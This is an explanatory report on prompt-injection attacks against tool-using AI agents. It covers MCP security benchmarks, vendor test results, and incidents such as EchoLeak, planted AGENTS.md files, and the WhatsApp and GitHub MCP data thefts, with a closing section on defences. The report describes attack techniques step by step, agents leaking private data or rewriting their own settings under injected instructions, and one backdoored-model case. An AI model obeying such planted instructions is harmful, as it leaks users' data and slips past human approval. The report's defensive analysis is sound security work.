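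Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *MCP Security Bench (MSB)*, ran real tools and checked the agent's workspace afterwards. Their 2,000 test cases combine 65 user tasks with 12 types of attack, using 304 ordinary tools and 405 malicious variants. The average attack success rate across ten models was 40.35%. This is higher than in MCPTox even though MSB has a stricter standard of proof, probably because the two benchmarks use such different attacks.

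The most successful attack type in MSB was a tool that requests information it doesn't need, such as the name of the model running the agent. It worked 76.5% of the time, but revealing a model's name is much less harmful than sending out payment records. GPT-5's overall rate of 37.17% obscures a large difference between two attack types. It gave out unneeded information in 98.75% of cases, but attacks that disguised a tool result as a message from the user succeeded in only 0.33%.

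Zhang and colleagues also calculated a combined score by multiplying the share of user tasks completed under attack by the share of attacks resisted. Llama 3.1 8B had the lowest attack success rate, at 19.74%, but it completed only 34.10% of the tasks and scored about 27%. GPT-5 completed 84.33% and scored about 53%, the highest score of the ten models.

In both benchmarks, more capable models tended to be more vulnerable. In MCPTox, turning on reasoning in the small model Qwen3-8B raised the attack success rate from 14.0% to 41.8%. One reason is that a model needs some skill with tools to carry out an attack. However, all these models date from 2025 or earlier, and the pattern no longer holds for every company's models.

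### Twelve set-ups, 18 models, 45 attacks

Developers usually build agents with a framework, a code library that connects the MCP servers to the model. A framework could check the servers' text before passing it to the model. In a study published in November 2026, Shaikh and Montaruli, who work at the software company Dynatrace, tested whether the choice of framework affects how often injection attacks succeed. They ran 18 models in each of eleven frameworks, and also through OpenAI's programming interface with no framework. With 45 attack scenarios, that makes 9,720 combinations.

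In each run, the agent had access to a legitimate server, which offered five tools for handling files and making web requests, and a second server that belonged to the attacker. A shared folder contained a made-up secret, and the user asked for something harmless. The researchers also set up a web server to act as the attacker's and log every request it received.

The attack succeeded in 2,113 of the 9,215 runs that gave a result, or 22.9%. Of the other 505 runs, 237 ended in an error, for reasons such as content filters and service failures. The remaining 268 couldn't take place, and 183 of those were runs with GPT-5.5, which some frameworks didn't support. Shaikh and Montaruli sorted the successes by the strength of the evidence:

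| What the logs show | Runs | Share of successes | Share of all valid runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The agent made a call or read a file for the attacker, but no request reached the attacker's web server | 1,371 | 64.9% | 14.9% |
| A request reached the attacker's web server without the secret | 487 | 23.0% | 5.3% |
| The secret arrived | 255 | 12.1% | 2.8% |

The secret verifiably arrived in only 2.8% of runs. That figure is a minimum, because the test design made arrival impossible in many cases. In 1,067 runs of the weakest group, the agent put the attacker's web address into a call to one of the malicious server's own tools. Those tools only recorded the call, but a real attacker's tool could have forwarded its contents. In another 290 runs, the agent read a planted file without sending anything, which is much weaker evidence of harm. The remaining 14 runs involved tools that the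 agent had no permission to use.

Injection attacks succeeded between 23.4% and 26.1% of the time in nine of the twelve set-ups. None of the frameworks checks tool descriptions, so such checks can't explain the three results outside that range.

Pydantic AI's attack success rate was low, at 16.6%, because it bans duplicate tool names. In 14 scenarios the malicious server reused the name of a legitimate tool, so the set-up failed before the model read anything, and the researchers counted 250 such runs as resistant. Without those runs, the rate is 123 out of 492, or 25.0%, which is in line with the others. An attacker could get around the ban by choosing a new name.

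AG2 scored only 4.6%, and none of its requests reached the attacker's web server. The models still wrote the malicious calls, but the part of AG2 that carries out calls rarely completed them. Shaikh and Montaruli warn against treating AG2 as a secure choice, since a different configuration would send the calls. They also didn't measure how well agents did ordinary tasks, so AG2 may have failed to complete legitimate calls as well.

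The highest rate was 34.4%, for smolagents, in which the model writes Python code and receives each tool as code with a description attached. Shaikh and Montaruli think this format gets around safety training that used structured tool definitions. Smolagents also does little checking of calls, which could explain the high rate too, but Shaikh and Montaruli didn't test the two explanations separately.

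Although the nine set-ups have similar averages, the rates for some models varied more between them. For Llama 4 Maverick, the rate varied by 36.5 percentage points, while for DeepSeek-R1 and Gemma 3 it didn't vary at all. The choice of framework could therefore still matter to a developer who has already chosen a model.

The differences between models were much larger:

| Company | Attack success rate by model |
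| --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 0.4%, Opus 4.8 1.5%, Sonnet 5 1.9%, Haiku 4.5 12.5%, Sonnet 4.5 14.5% |
| DeepSeek | R1 3.6%, V3.2 44.0% |
| Google | Gemma 3 27B 4.1% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 12.4%, GPT-OSS-120B 38.1% |
| Mistral | Large 2 21.6%, Ministral 3 14B 34.3%, Large 3 43.7% |
| Zhipu | GLM-5 24.3% |
| Meta | Llama 4 Scout 28.1%, Llama 4 Maverick 44.1% |
| Alibaba | Qwen3-Next-80B 29.8% |
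| Amazon | Nova Pro 49.7% |

Anthropic's newer models resisted injection attacks far better than its older ones, but Mistral Large 3 did twice as badly as Mistral Large 2. Shaikh and Montaruli conclude that a company's investment in safety training probably matters more than a model's size or age, though they couldn't rule out that other differences between the models explained the results.

Some models now recognise these attacks. Claude Opus 4.8 explicitly refused in 223 runs, citing the poisoned description, which is a big change from the refusal rates in MCPTox. But in 4 of the 10 successful attacks on Claude Sonnet 5, the model identified the text as a prompt injection and still made the call the attacker wanted.

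Poisoned tool descriptions accounted for most of the successes, with a success rate of 27.2%. Hiding an instruction in invisible characters never worked in 209 runs. An instruction in Chinese or German that claimed to be a compliance rule worked 66.0% of the time, which suggests that safety training is weaker outside English. The most successful broad category, at 51.9%, was *parameter binding*, which targets the values the agent enters in a call. Attacks on a call's inputs also had the highest success rates in MCPTox and MSB. In such attacks, the agent often makes the call the user wanted with one detail changed or added, so the model has less to notice.

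The measurements are fairly solid. A second run of the whole experiment changed the overall rate by 0.1 percentage points, and 93.5% of combinations gave the same verdict. The researchers also checked 1,259 transcripts by hand. What the results say about other situations is less certain:

- Each run had a single user message, so the study shows little about long conversations or several agents working together.
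- The attacks came from published techniques and were the same for every model. A model may have resisted because it had seen similar text in training, and an attacker who tailored the text might do better.
- The malicious server was already connected. The rates therefore don't include the chance that a user would install it in the first place.
- The study measured theft of data and not, for instance, damaged files.

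### The Gray Swan benchmark

Gray Swan, a company that tests the security of AI systems, runs public competitions in which people try to hijack leading models. It worked with several model developers and two government bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and Britain's AI Security Institute, to build its Indirect Prompt Injection benchmark from the results. The attacks are designed to cause irreversible harm, such as leaking private data, destroying files or making payments.

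Anthropic reported results in the system card for Claude Opus 5, its July 2026 report on the model's abilities and safety tests. This version of the benchmark had 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks, which Gray Swan chose because they worked on several models.

| Model | Success within 1 attempt | Success within 15 attempts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | not given | 2.6% |
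| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | not given | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | not given | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | not given | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | not given | 43.9% |

The Claude models ran without extra safeguards, while the other companies' models ran through their public services, which may have had some. If anything, this should have helped those companies' models. The choice of models attacked in the competition is a bigger problem for comparisons, because contestants tailor their attacks to those models, which then do worse on the benchmark. Anthropic warns that the result for Gemini 3.1 Pro isn't comparable for this reason.

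By September, when Anthropic published the card for Claude Fable 5.1, Gray Swan had enlarged the benchmark to 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks. Fable 5.1 had the lowest rate, at 1.0% within 15 attempts. The best model from another company was Gemini 3.7 Flash, at 9.2%, and most of the others were between 24% and 53%. The rate for Opus 5 rose from 2.0% to 4.8%, although the model was the same. One likely reason is the new attacks. Another is that Anthropic now ran its misuse filters during the test, and when these block a request, an older model answers it.

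### What repeated attempts do

A real attacker can usually try more than once. If every attempt has the same chance *p* of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^k

For Opus 5 in July, the success rate per attempt (p) was 0.2% and the number of attempts (k) was 15, so the formula predicts 3.0%. The benchmark result was 2.0%. Rounding explains part of the gap, since the true rate per attempt could be as low as 0.15%, but even that would give 2.2%. The gap is wider for GPT-5.6 Sol, where the formula predicts about 38% from a rate of 3.1% per attempt and the result was 20.0%.

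The likely explanation is that the successes are concentrated in a few scenarios. Suppose attacks worked 5% of the time in 4 scenarios out of 100, and never in the other 96. The average rate per attempt would still be 0.2%. Extra attempts would help only in those 4 scenarios, where the chance of success within 15 attempts would be 54%. Across all 100 scenarios, that chance would be 2.1%, close to the reported figure.

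Anthropic's tests of agents that operate a computer through its screen show more clearly that success rates vary by scenario. The attacker had 200 attempts at each of 14 scenarios. Against Opus 4.8, 7.1% of all attempts succeeded. If every attempt had had that chance of success, at least one would almost certainly have succeeded in each scenario, but none succeeded in 7 of them. Against Opus 5, about 15 of the 2,800 attempts succeeded, all in the same scenario.

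An average success rate can therefore overstate the risk for most users and greatly understate it for a few. A company's risk depends heavily on whether its use of an agent resembles one of the weak scenarios, and a single percentage can't show that.

As Anthropic points out, an attacker can also send the same email to a thousand inboxes. At a success rate of 0.1%, that would compromise one agent on average. The benchmark's attacks are the best from a large competition, though, so a typical malicious email would probably succeed less often.

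### Results by surface, with and without safeguards

Developers often report results by *surface*, the kind of environment the agent works in, and these results can differ widely even for one model. VentureBeat reported in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a coding test without safeguards, but that 17.8% of single attempts succeeded when it operated a computer through its screen.

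For the July card, Anthropic tested coding and computer use with Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan that improves its attacks by practising on the test scenarios. It tested web browsing with attacks by professional testers, with ten attempts per scenario. The rates below are for models that reason before they act. Figures in brackets are the number of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded.

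| Surface | Model | Without safeguards | With safeguards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coding | Opus 4.8 | 7.03% (23 of 40) | 2.09% (15 of 40) |
| Coding | Opus 5 | 0.56% (13 of 40) | 0.18% (4 of 40) |
| Computer use | Opus 4.8 | 7.14% (7 of 14) | 5.11% (8 of 14) |
| Computer use | Opus 5 | 0.54% (1 of 14) | 0.25% (1 of 14) |
| Browsing | Opus 4.8 | 31.5% (81 of 129) | 0.08% (1 of 129) |
| Browsing | Opus 5 | 3.70% (11 of 129) | 0% (0 of 129) |

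For coding and computer use, the safeguard is a check that inspects each tool result before the model acts on it. For browsing, Anthropic adds a second check that can block a dangerous call, and the two checks together almost eliminated successful attacks. The safeguard reduced successful attacks much less in computer use.

The Decoder reported the browsing result under the headline *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. The 0% applies to Anthropic's own product with both checks switched on, and it comes from only 1,290 attempts across 129 scenarios. When none of *n* independent attempts succeeds, the 95% upper confidence limit on the true success rate is about 3/*n*, or 0.23% for 1,290 attempts. If attempts at the same scenario tend to succeed or fail together, the number of scenarios is the better basis, and the limit is about 2.3%.

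A model that resists attacks well on one surface won't necessarily do so on another. Without safeguards, attacks on Claude Mythos 5 succeeded 0.45% of the time in coding but 29.7% of the time in browsing. Claude Sonnet 5 was the most resistant model in the browsing test, with an attack success rate of 0.93%, but it did worse than Opus 5 on the Gray Swan benchmark.

A later correction shows how much the settings matter. Gray Swan discovered that the newest Claude models had been reasoning in tests that were meant to run without it. In the July card, the success rate of attacks against Opus 5 in computer use without reasoning was 0.39%. The corrected figure in September was 3.57%, compared with 0.18% when the model reasoned.

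### A stronger attacker

The September card also has the worst results for Anthropic's recent models. Gray Swan trained a new version of Shade for coding, for longer and on more varied attacks. It then ran the old and new versions on the same 40 scenarios, with 200 attempts at each. These are the rates for models that reason:

| Model | Old attacker, no safeguards | New attacker, no safeguards | New attacker, with safeguards |
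| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 56.87% | 12.80% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.70% | 86.87% | 34.09% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 90.93% | 18.21% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 19.47% | 15.76% |

Opus 5 had looked very secure in July, mostly because the old attacker wasn't good enough. The new attacker succeeded nine times out of ten. With safeguards, its success rate was much lower, but it still found at least one attack that worked in every one of the 40 scenarios.

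Anthropic considers this a stress test, not a forecast, because the attacker practised on the test scenarios. A real attacker wouldn't know exactly what the target looks like and might get caught after repeated failures. This reasoning seems right for an attack on one company's private set-up, but it is less reassuring for a popular coding agent, which an attacker can install and practise on for as long as necessary.

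The results for Fable 5.1 are hard to interpret because the older Opus 4.8 answered about 64% of the requests in the test. Opus 4.8 takes over when Anthropic's filter against cybersecurity misuse blocks a request to Fable 5.1. Every successful attack came through Opus 4.8, and none came through the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. Fable 5.1 may well be much more resistant, but the filter probably removed the requests that looked most like hacking, so it may have faced easier attacks. The success rate for the whole system matters more to users, because Opus 4.8 may answer their requests even when they choose Fable 5.1.

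Anthropic released Fable 5.2, the successor to Fable 5.1, on 9 November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). The rates above may not apply to Fable 5.2.

### Why the results disagree

Claude Opus 4.8 was included in enough of these tests to show how much one model's results can vary from test to test. All the figures are for single attempts without safeguards against injection.

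| Test | Attacks | Success rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gray Swan benchmark, July | Fixed set from a public competition | 0.5% |
| Shaikh and Montaruli | Fixed set from published techniques | 1.5% |
| Shade, coding | Automated attacker that practised on the scenarios | 7.03% |
| Shade, computer use | Automated attacker that practised on the scenarios | 7.14% |
| Anthropic's browsing test | Written by professional testers | 31.5% |

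The quality of the attacks seems to matter most. A fixed set of attacks becomes less useful as developers train their models against it, and a low score may only mean that the attacks are old. The comparison between the two versions of Shade is the best evidence for this, because the scenarios and the number of attempts stayed the same. An adaptive attack better shows what a determined attacker could do, but the result depends on the attacker's effort and access. Neither kind of test measures how often attacks succeed in everyday use.

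Attackers also do better when they have practised on a similar model. In the September version of the browsing test, the testers developed their attacks against Opus 4.7 and then reused them on newer models. If the July attacks were also developed against Opus 4.7, that could partly explain the very high attack success rate for Opus 4.8, the next model in the series.

The definition of success can reverse a model's ranking. DeepSeek-R1 was one of the most vulnerable models in MCPTox, with an attack success rate of 70.9%, but one of the most resistant in the tests by Shaikh and Montaruli, at 3.6%. MCPTox counted an attack as successful if the model wrote a harmful call, whereas the later study required the agent to make the call in a working system. DeepSeek-R1 may just have been bad at using tools in the later study. Shaikh and Montaruli didn't measure how well the models did ordinary tasks,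 so their low rates for some weaker models are doubtful evidence of security.

Who ran and published each test also matters. Anthropic designed the browsing test and chose which results to put in its cards, including those for its competitors' models. Its lead is probably real, though, because Gray Swan ran the benchmark, and Shaikh and Montaruli, who have no stake in Claude, also found low rates for Anthropic's recent models. Anthropic also published the 90.93% result, which it could have left out.

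The closest figure for an agent like Dana's, which reads tickets and calls business tools, comes from the tool-use part of the September benchmark. None of those attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded within 15 attempts, even without safeguards against injection. But the attacks were fixed in advance, and the stronger version of Shade has only been used on coding agents. The September card gives no rate for a business agent facing an attacker that strong.

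## What has gone wrong in deployed systems?

Researchers have hijacked many widely used agents with text from connected tools and data sources, but there are few publicly confirmed attacks on real users. Of the eight main cases below, two involved real attackers, one of whom did not need to influence the model. The other six are demonstrations with no known victims.

### Attacks on real users

Companies use Postmark to send email from their software. In 2025 someone unconnected with Postmark published a package named postmark-mcp on npm, a public library of JavaScript code. The package was an MCP server that let an agent send email through Postmark, and for fifteen versions it did only that. Koi Security reported in September 2025 that the next version added one line of code that sent a hidden copy of every outgoing email to an address the developer controlled.

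The agent called the tool as its user wanted, and the server made the copy after the host had passed on the call. No injected text entered the agent's context, so an agent that resisted every prompt injection would have leaked the same emails. The package had about 1,500 downloads a week, but that doesn't show how many people sent real mail through it. It soon disappeared from npm, but that didn't protect people who had already installed it. Postmark advised them to uninstall it and change any passwords they had sent by email.

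The other real attack used a text file. Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable* (October 2026) reports that a coding agent on a company's computer was about to install malware when Forever Security's own monitoring software stopped it. The agent was following a file named AGENTS.md in the Downloads folder. Developers put such files in a project folder to give coding agents instructions, for example on how to run tests, and OpenAI's Codex reads them before it starts work. This one looked like ordinary engineering guidelines, but an instruction near the end was to install a malicious npm package.

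Forever Security's researchers then ran the same file on an isolated machine. The file led Codex to add an entry for a new tool server to its own settings, including a command that installed the package (David, 2026, *AGENTS.md in Downloads*). Those settings apply to the whole computer, so later sessions in other folders would load the entry too. One planted text file could therefore give the attacker a lasting connection to the agent.

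*AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (Markovic, 2026) reports that Codex ran the planted command in more than 90% of attempts. Most attempts used a harmless program that opens a calculator, and the researchers ran the real package only once. The file's length and dull tone seem to have helped the attack, because Codex refuses a short request to install the package.

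For Claude Code, the researchers wrote a different file, which presented a settings change as a switch to the company's internal gateway. In about half of the attempts, Claude Code made the change and sent its requests, along with the user's login token, to a server the researchers controlled. It normally asks a person to approve such a change. The researchers found Claude Code much harder to fool, but the two percentages aren't comparable because they come from different attacks.

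Nobody knows how the file reached the customer's computer. Forever Security built a web page that saves such a file to the Downloads folder without a click, but David points out that the real attacker may have used another route. When the news site BleepingComputer tried the page, Chrome, Edge and Firefox saved the file with only a notification, while Brave asked first. How much harm the installation would have done is also unclear, because the package belongs to a campaign that spreads Windows malware, yet the planted file used a Mac program to start the installation.

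npm has removed the package. Forever Security argues that OpenAI and Anthropic have nothing to patch, because they built their agents to follow instruction files. That seems too strong. A host could refuse to trust a folder that websites can write to, or always ask before an agent changes its own settings. Training a model to rank tool results below the user's requests would probably help less, because the agent treats this file as legitimate instructions in the first place. NVIDIA had already demonstrated a related attack on Codex, in which a compromised code library planted the file. An attacker who controls a library can already run some code on the machine, however, so the file added less to what that attacker could do.

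### Demonstrations on chat, code and office tools

Invariant Labs' *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (2025) describes two ways to steal data from an agent connected to WhatsApp through a trustworthy server. In the first, the user had also connected another server, with a tool that returned a fact of the day. The tool's description was harmless when the user approved it, but the server changed the description the second time the server started. The new description caused the agent to send its WhatsApp messages to the attacker's number with the user's chat history attached. The attack could steal only chats already in the agent's context.

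Cursor, the host in this test, asked the user to confirm the message, but its confirmation box showed a phone number and what looked like a short greeting. The stolen text was far to the right, where the user would see it only by scrolling.

In the second experiment, the attacker needed no malicious server and only sent the user a WhatsApp message. The message entered the context when the agent listed recent chats, and the agent then leaked the user's contacts. This attack was somewhat harder, because the text from the first experiment failed until the researchers made it look like part of the tool result's structure. Neither experiment relied on a bug in the WhatsApp server, so its developer had nothing to patch. The host could have made both attacks easier to notice by displaying the whole message, and the first easier still by alerting the user to the changed definition.

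The following month, the same company showed a similar theft through GitHub's official server. The test account in Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) had a public code repository and several private ones. Anyone can report a problem, called an issue, in a public repository, and the researchers planted instructions in an issue there. When the user asked Claude 4 Opus, then a very recent model, to look at the open issues, it read the planted text, collected information from the private repositories and published it in a proposed code change on the public one. The leaked details included the user's salary and plans to move to South America.

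Claude Desktop asks the user to confirm each tool call by default, but Invariant Labs observed that many people choose "Always Allow" and stop watching. The company doesn't consider the problem a flaw in the code of GitHub's server, and thinks GitHub can't solve it alone. Invariant Labs recommends giving an agent access only to the repositories it needs, or limiting it to one repository per session.

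In August 2025, GitHub (2025) announced that its server would check tool calls involving public repositories for secrets such as access tokens. This blocks one of the most damaging kinds of leak. But the check would probably have missed the data in the demonstration, because a salary doesn't look like an access token.

Data can also leak through features that people don't usually think of as sending messages, such as link previews. Embrace The Red's *Security Advisory* describes a case involving a Slack server that Anthropic had published. A user asked the agent to analyse a document containing planted text, and the agent then posted a link in Slack that contained private data. When Slack fetched the linked page to show a preview, the request carried the data to an outside server. Even an agent that posts only in a private channel could therefore leak data outside the organisation. Anthropic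 no longer maintains the Slack server, so anyone still running it would probably have to turn off the previews themselves.

EchoLeak, which has the number CVE-2025-32711 in the public register of security flaws, exploited a similar automatic request in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software. Aim Security, which discovered the flaw, made it public in June 2025. The attack had four steps:

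1. The attacker sent the victim an ordinary-looking email. It got past Microsoft's filter for injected instructions because its wording seemed to address a human reader.
2. The victim later asked Copilot a question about work, and the retrieval system put the email into the context alongside internal documents.
3. Copilot followed the email's instructions and put private data into the address of an image.
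4. The victim's browser loaded the image automatically, which sent the data out.

The victim didn't have to open the email or click on anything. Microsoft rated the flaw critical, fixed it on its own servers and said no customers had been affected.

### The reports of July and August 2026

The Next Web's *Four teams just broke AI agents four ways in ten days* (2026) presents four findings from July 2026 as examples of the same flaw. Only one was an injection through a connection. For that one, researchers connected an agent to an inbox and sent it emails from an account they controlled. The emails got through the spam filter, and in more than half of cases the agent saved the researchers' instructions in its memory without warning the user.

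Manifold Security found that another browser extension could start tasks in Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's extension, by faking a click, because Claude for Chrome did not check whether a person had clicked. A click can start any of nine built-in tasks, some of which read the user's Gmail, documents or calendar. The attacker could choose among these tasks but couldn't write a new one, because Anthropic had blocked this in May after an earlier flaw. A filter for suspicious text would not have helped, since the instructions were Anthropic's own.

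TechRadar (2026) reports that Manifold Security told Anthropic about the problem on 21 May and received an acknowledgement the next day. The Hacker News (2026) examined the version current in July and confirmed that the flaw was still unpatched as of 14 July. In the default mode, the user still has to approve the task. The danger is greatest for people who have switched on "Act without asking", because the task then runs without their approval.

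Another team attacked the model itself. Katie Paxton-Fear and two colleagues at Semgrep, a software security company, spent less than £75 training an open model to write code with a hidden security hole. They needed only ten tainted examples. Checks on incoming text can't catch this, because the harmful behaviour is already in the model before it reads anything.

PromptArmor tracked 2,517 connectors, which link ChatGPT and Claude to services such as Gmail and Slack, and found that 931 of them changed within six weeks. Their operators added 1,686 tools and rewrote 1,127 tool descriptions. Dropbox's connector grew from eight tools, none of which could destroy data, to 24, including four that can. The survey included no attack, and all these changes could be legitimate, but there were so many that a malicious one would be easy to overlook.

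At the Black Hat security conference in August, Zenity Labs demonstrated attacks on five AI browsers: Claude in Chrome, Gemini in Chrome, Perplexity Comet, ChatGPT Atlas and Copilot Edge. Notebookcheck (2026) reports that an email, a calendar invitation or a link under a social media post was enough to carry out an attack, without the victim clicking on anything. According to CTech, the attacks ranged from data theft to control of the whole computer.

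Zenity's demonstration does not necessarily contradict Anthropic's July test, in which none of 1,290 browsing attacks succeeded against Claude Opus 5 with safeguards on. A demonstration has to work only once, and the researchers can prepare it for as long as they like. Zenity may also have attacked a different model or used different settings.

### Which limits would have stopped the attacks

Five of the eight cases had all three conditions for data theft (private data, untrusted content and a way to send information out). The last column of this table is a judgement based on how each attack worked, because nobody repeated the attacks with narrower permissions.

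| Case | Did it have all three conditions? | Would narrower permissions alone have stopped it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| postmark-mcp | No, the server's own code copied the emails | No, the server needed permission to send email |
| Planted instruction file | Not needed, since the aim was to run code | Probably, if the agent couldn't change its settings or install software |
| WhatsApp | Yes | Only if the agent couldn't send messages |
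| GitHub | Yes | Yes, with access to the public repository only |
| Slack server | Yes | Not by restricting the agent to a private channel |
| EchoLeak | Yes | No, though access to fewer files would have limited the loss |
| Memory planted by email | Not needed to save the false note | Yes, if the agent couldn't save notes while reading email |
| AI browsers | Yes, in the data thefts | Partly, since a browser without the user's logins has less to steal |

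The GitHub attack is the clearest case for narrower permissions. Willison's *GitHub MCP Exploited* describes how GitHub's server combined all three conditions on its own. The user had asked only about issues in a public repository, so the agent didn't need access to the private ones. The WhatsApp agent is harder to restrict because people connect it to read and send messages. Its host could still limit whom the agent may write to, which would have blocked messages to the attacker's number but also to any new contact.

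In the Slack and EchoLeak cases, software other than the agent made the request that carried the data out, so a list of an agent's tools doesn't show every way it can leak data.

Asking the user for approval gave weak protection in several cases. The WhatsApp user saw only part of the message, and a GitHub user who had chosen "Always Allow" would not have been asked. Approval would not have protected even a careful postmark-mcp user, because the screen showed the email they wanted to send but not the hidden copy.

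### How common are real attempts?

The best count of injection attempts covers public web pages. Google published it in April 2026 after searching Common Crawl, an archive that saves two to three billion pages a month. A program first looked for phrases typical of prompt injections. Google's Gemini model then classified each match by purpose, and people checked the results. Most of the program's matches were harmless, because research papers and articles about prompt injection quote the same phrases.

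Most of the remaining attempts were harmless or crude. Many were pranks, such as invisible instructions for an AI assistant to change its tone. Some site owners wanted AI summaries to include useful context, and others wanted assistants to recommend their business over competitors. Still others tried to keep agents out, including one who lured them to a page that never finishes loading.

Google found few attempts to steal data, and the example it shows was an experiment by the site's owner. Some other sites had instructions to delete all the files on the user's machine, which Google thought were unlikely to work. It saw no significant use of the more advanced methods that security researchers had published in 2025.

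The number of malicious attempts rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google gives neither absolute figures nor the exact share of attempts that were crude or harmless. The archive's monthly snapshots differ in size, and Google does not mention adjusting for that, so part of the rise may come from a larger snapshot. Google's search also left out most social media and could miss injections with unusual wording. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that Forcepoint, a security company, published its own evidence of real attempts in the same week.

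Google counted planted instructions, but it can't tell from an archive how many attacks succeeded, because the archive has no record of whether an agent read these pages or what it did next. The search also didn't cover private emails, support tickets or tool definitions, which matter more for a business agent like Dana's.

Incident reports can't fill that gap, because people seldom report failed attacks and can't report ones they don't detect. Both real attacks described above were discovered through traces that another attacker might not leave. Koi could read postmark-mcp's code because npm is public, but a server running on its operator's own machines could copy emails without exposing its code. Forever Security's alert concerned a package already known to be malicious, and a new one might not have triggered it. Logs may not help either, since an injected action can look like an ordinary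 call.

Most of the reports also come from companies that sell protection for agents, including Invariant Labs, Forever Security and Zenity, which announced $125 million in new funding in the week of its demonstrations. These companies have good reason to look for real problems, but also to make them sound common. For example, Forever Security states that about half of its customers run a coding agent in the Downloads folder, but elsewhere in the same report it gives half as the share of companies where employees use coding agents at all. If both figures described the same companies, someone would be running an agent in Downloads at every company that has one, which is hard to believe. David could not check the figures independently.

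Even a complete list of incidents wouldn't be enough to estimate an individual user's risk. The estimate would also require the number of agents that read outside text without incident, which none of these reports gives.

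## Can injected text be marked, filtered out or resisted through training?

When a stranger's email reaches Dana's agent inside ticket 4182, the host can mark the text as untrusted or pass it through a filter. The shop can also choose a model whose developer trained it to ignore instructions from such sources. Each defence leaves at least some of the stranger's words where the model can read them, so none can rule out an attack. They make attacks fail more often, but how much more often depends on how hard the attacker tries.

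### Marking outside text

Microsoft's *spotlighting* alters outside text so that the model can tell it apart from its instructions. *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (Hines, Lopez and colleagues, 2024) describes three versions. In each, the system prompt tells the model how to recognise the outside text and that it must not follow any instructions in it.

- *Delimiting* puts a marker before and after the text.
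- *Datamarking* puts a marker between all the words, so that "please refund me" becomes "please^refund^me".
- *Encoding* converts the whole text into a code such as base64, which capable models can read without a separate decoding step.

The researchers hid an instruction to reply with a single keyword in 1,000 documents, then gave the documents to models from 2023. When GPT-3.5 Turbo summarised them without a defence, it followed the instruction 50% to 60% of the time. A warning in the system prompt made almost no difference. Delimiters about halved the rate, datamarking cut it to 3.1% and encoding cut it to zero. In a question-answering task, the rates were 8.0% with datamarking and 1.8% with encoding.

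Datamarking did not lower GPT-3.5 Turbo's scores on four language tests, but encoding lowered them sharply. GPT-4 still scored well on most of the tests with encoded text. Base64 also makes a text about a third longer, which adds to the processing needed for every pass.

An attacker who learns the marker can forge it, so Hines and colleagues advise against plain delimiters and suggest a new random marker for each request. If the marker has *k* characters from a set of *N*, the chance of guessing it is 1/*N*^*k*, or one in 3.2 million for five characters from a set of 20. Microsoft now describes its delimiters as randomised. Random markers prevent forgery, but a model can still follow a persuasive instruction inside correctly marked text.

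Delimiters have done much less for agents. *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing* (Yu, Cheng and Liu, 2026) tested them on the AgentDojo benchmark. The strongest of three fixed attacks succeeded 25.1% of the time against Qwen3-32B with delimiters and 29.8% without. For Llama 3.1 70B, the rates were 13.2% and 22.2%.

It is also unclear why marking works. Google's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes a version that inserts a marker after every eight characters of an email. This worked mainly by breaking up the tokens of the attack text, which made the model less likely to respond to it. The Google team expected the method to work poorly in some languages. If that explanation is right, marking may not have made the model much better at identifying where text comes from.

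### Classifiers and false alarms

A classifier is a model that scores text for signs of an attack. The host sends each tool result to the classifier before the agent reads it. If the score is above a threshold, the host blocks the result, removes the suspicious part or warns the agent. Microsoft's Prompt Shields works this way, and Microsoft keeps updating it because the classifier is trained on known attack techniques.

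Real attacks are probably rare among the results that a business agent reads, so even a good classifier is hard to use. Suppose the bicycle shop's agent reads 10,000 results, 5 of which contain attacks. A classifier that catches 4 of the attacks and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless results would raise about 104 alarms, about 100 of them false.

In general, if a share *r* of results contain attacks, the classifier catches a share *d* of those and wrongly flags a share *f* of the rest, then

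share of alarms that are real = *rd* / (*rd* + (1 − *r*)*f*)

This table keeps the number of attacks caught at 4 and varies the false-alarm rate:

| False-alarm rate | False alarms per 10,000 results | Share of alarms that are real |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 1,000 | 0.4% |
| 1% | 100 | 3.8% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 29% |
| 0.04% | 4 | 50% |

The lower rows flatter the classifier, because a stricter threshold for raising an alarm usually means missing more attacks.

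Checking 104 alarms at two minutes each would take Dana about three and a half hours, and she might stop looking carefully after the first few dozen false ones. Blocking every flagged result automatically would interrupt about 100 ordinary jobs. Longer jobs are more likely to be interrupted. With a 1% false-alarm rate, a job that reads 3 results has a 3% chance of at least one false alarm, while one that reads 50 has a 39% chance.

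In tests, defenses often disrupt legitimate work more than this example suggests. Yu and colleagues tested a small open-source detector from Protect AI. With Qwen3-32B, it reduced the strongest attack's success rate from 29.8% to 6.3%, but the share of tasks the agent completed without an attack fell from 83.5% to 37.1%. *Taxonomy, Evaluation and Exploitation of IPI-Centric LLM Agent Defense Frameworks* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found false-alarm rates of around 10% for most of the tested systems that inspect an agent's data or actions.

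A false alarm does less damage if the host responds mildly. When Task Shield, one of the systems in that study, suspects an attack, it prompts the agent to reconsider its action and lets it continue. It raised very many false alarms, but agents completed 83.5% of tasks with it and 80.4% without it. Because of the extra checking, Task Shield used about 60 times as many tokens as the unprotected agent.

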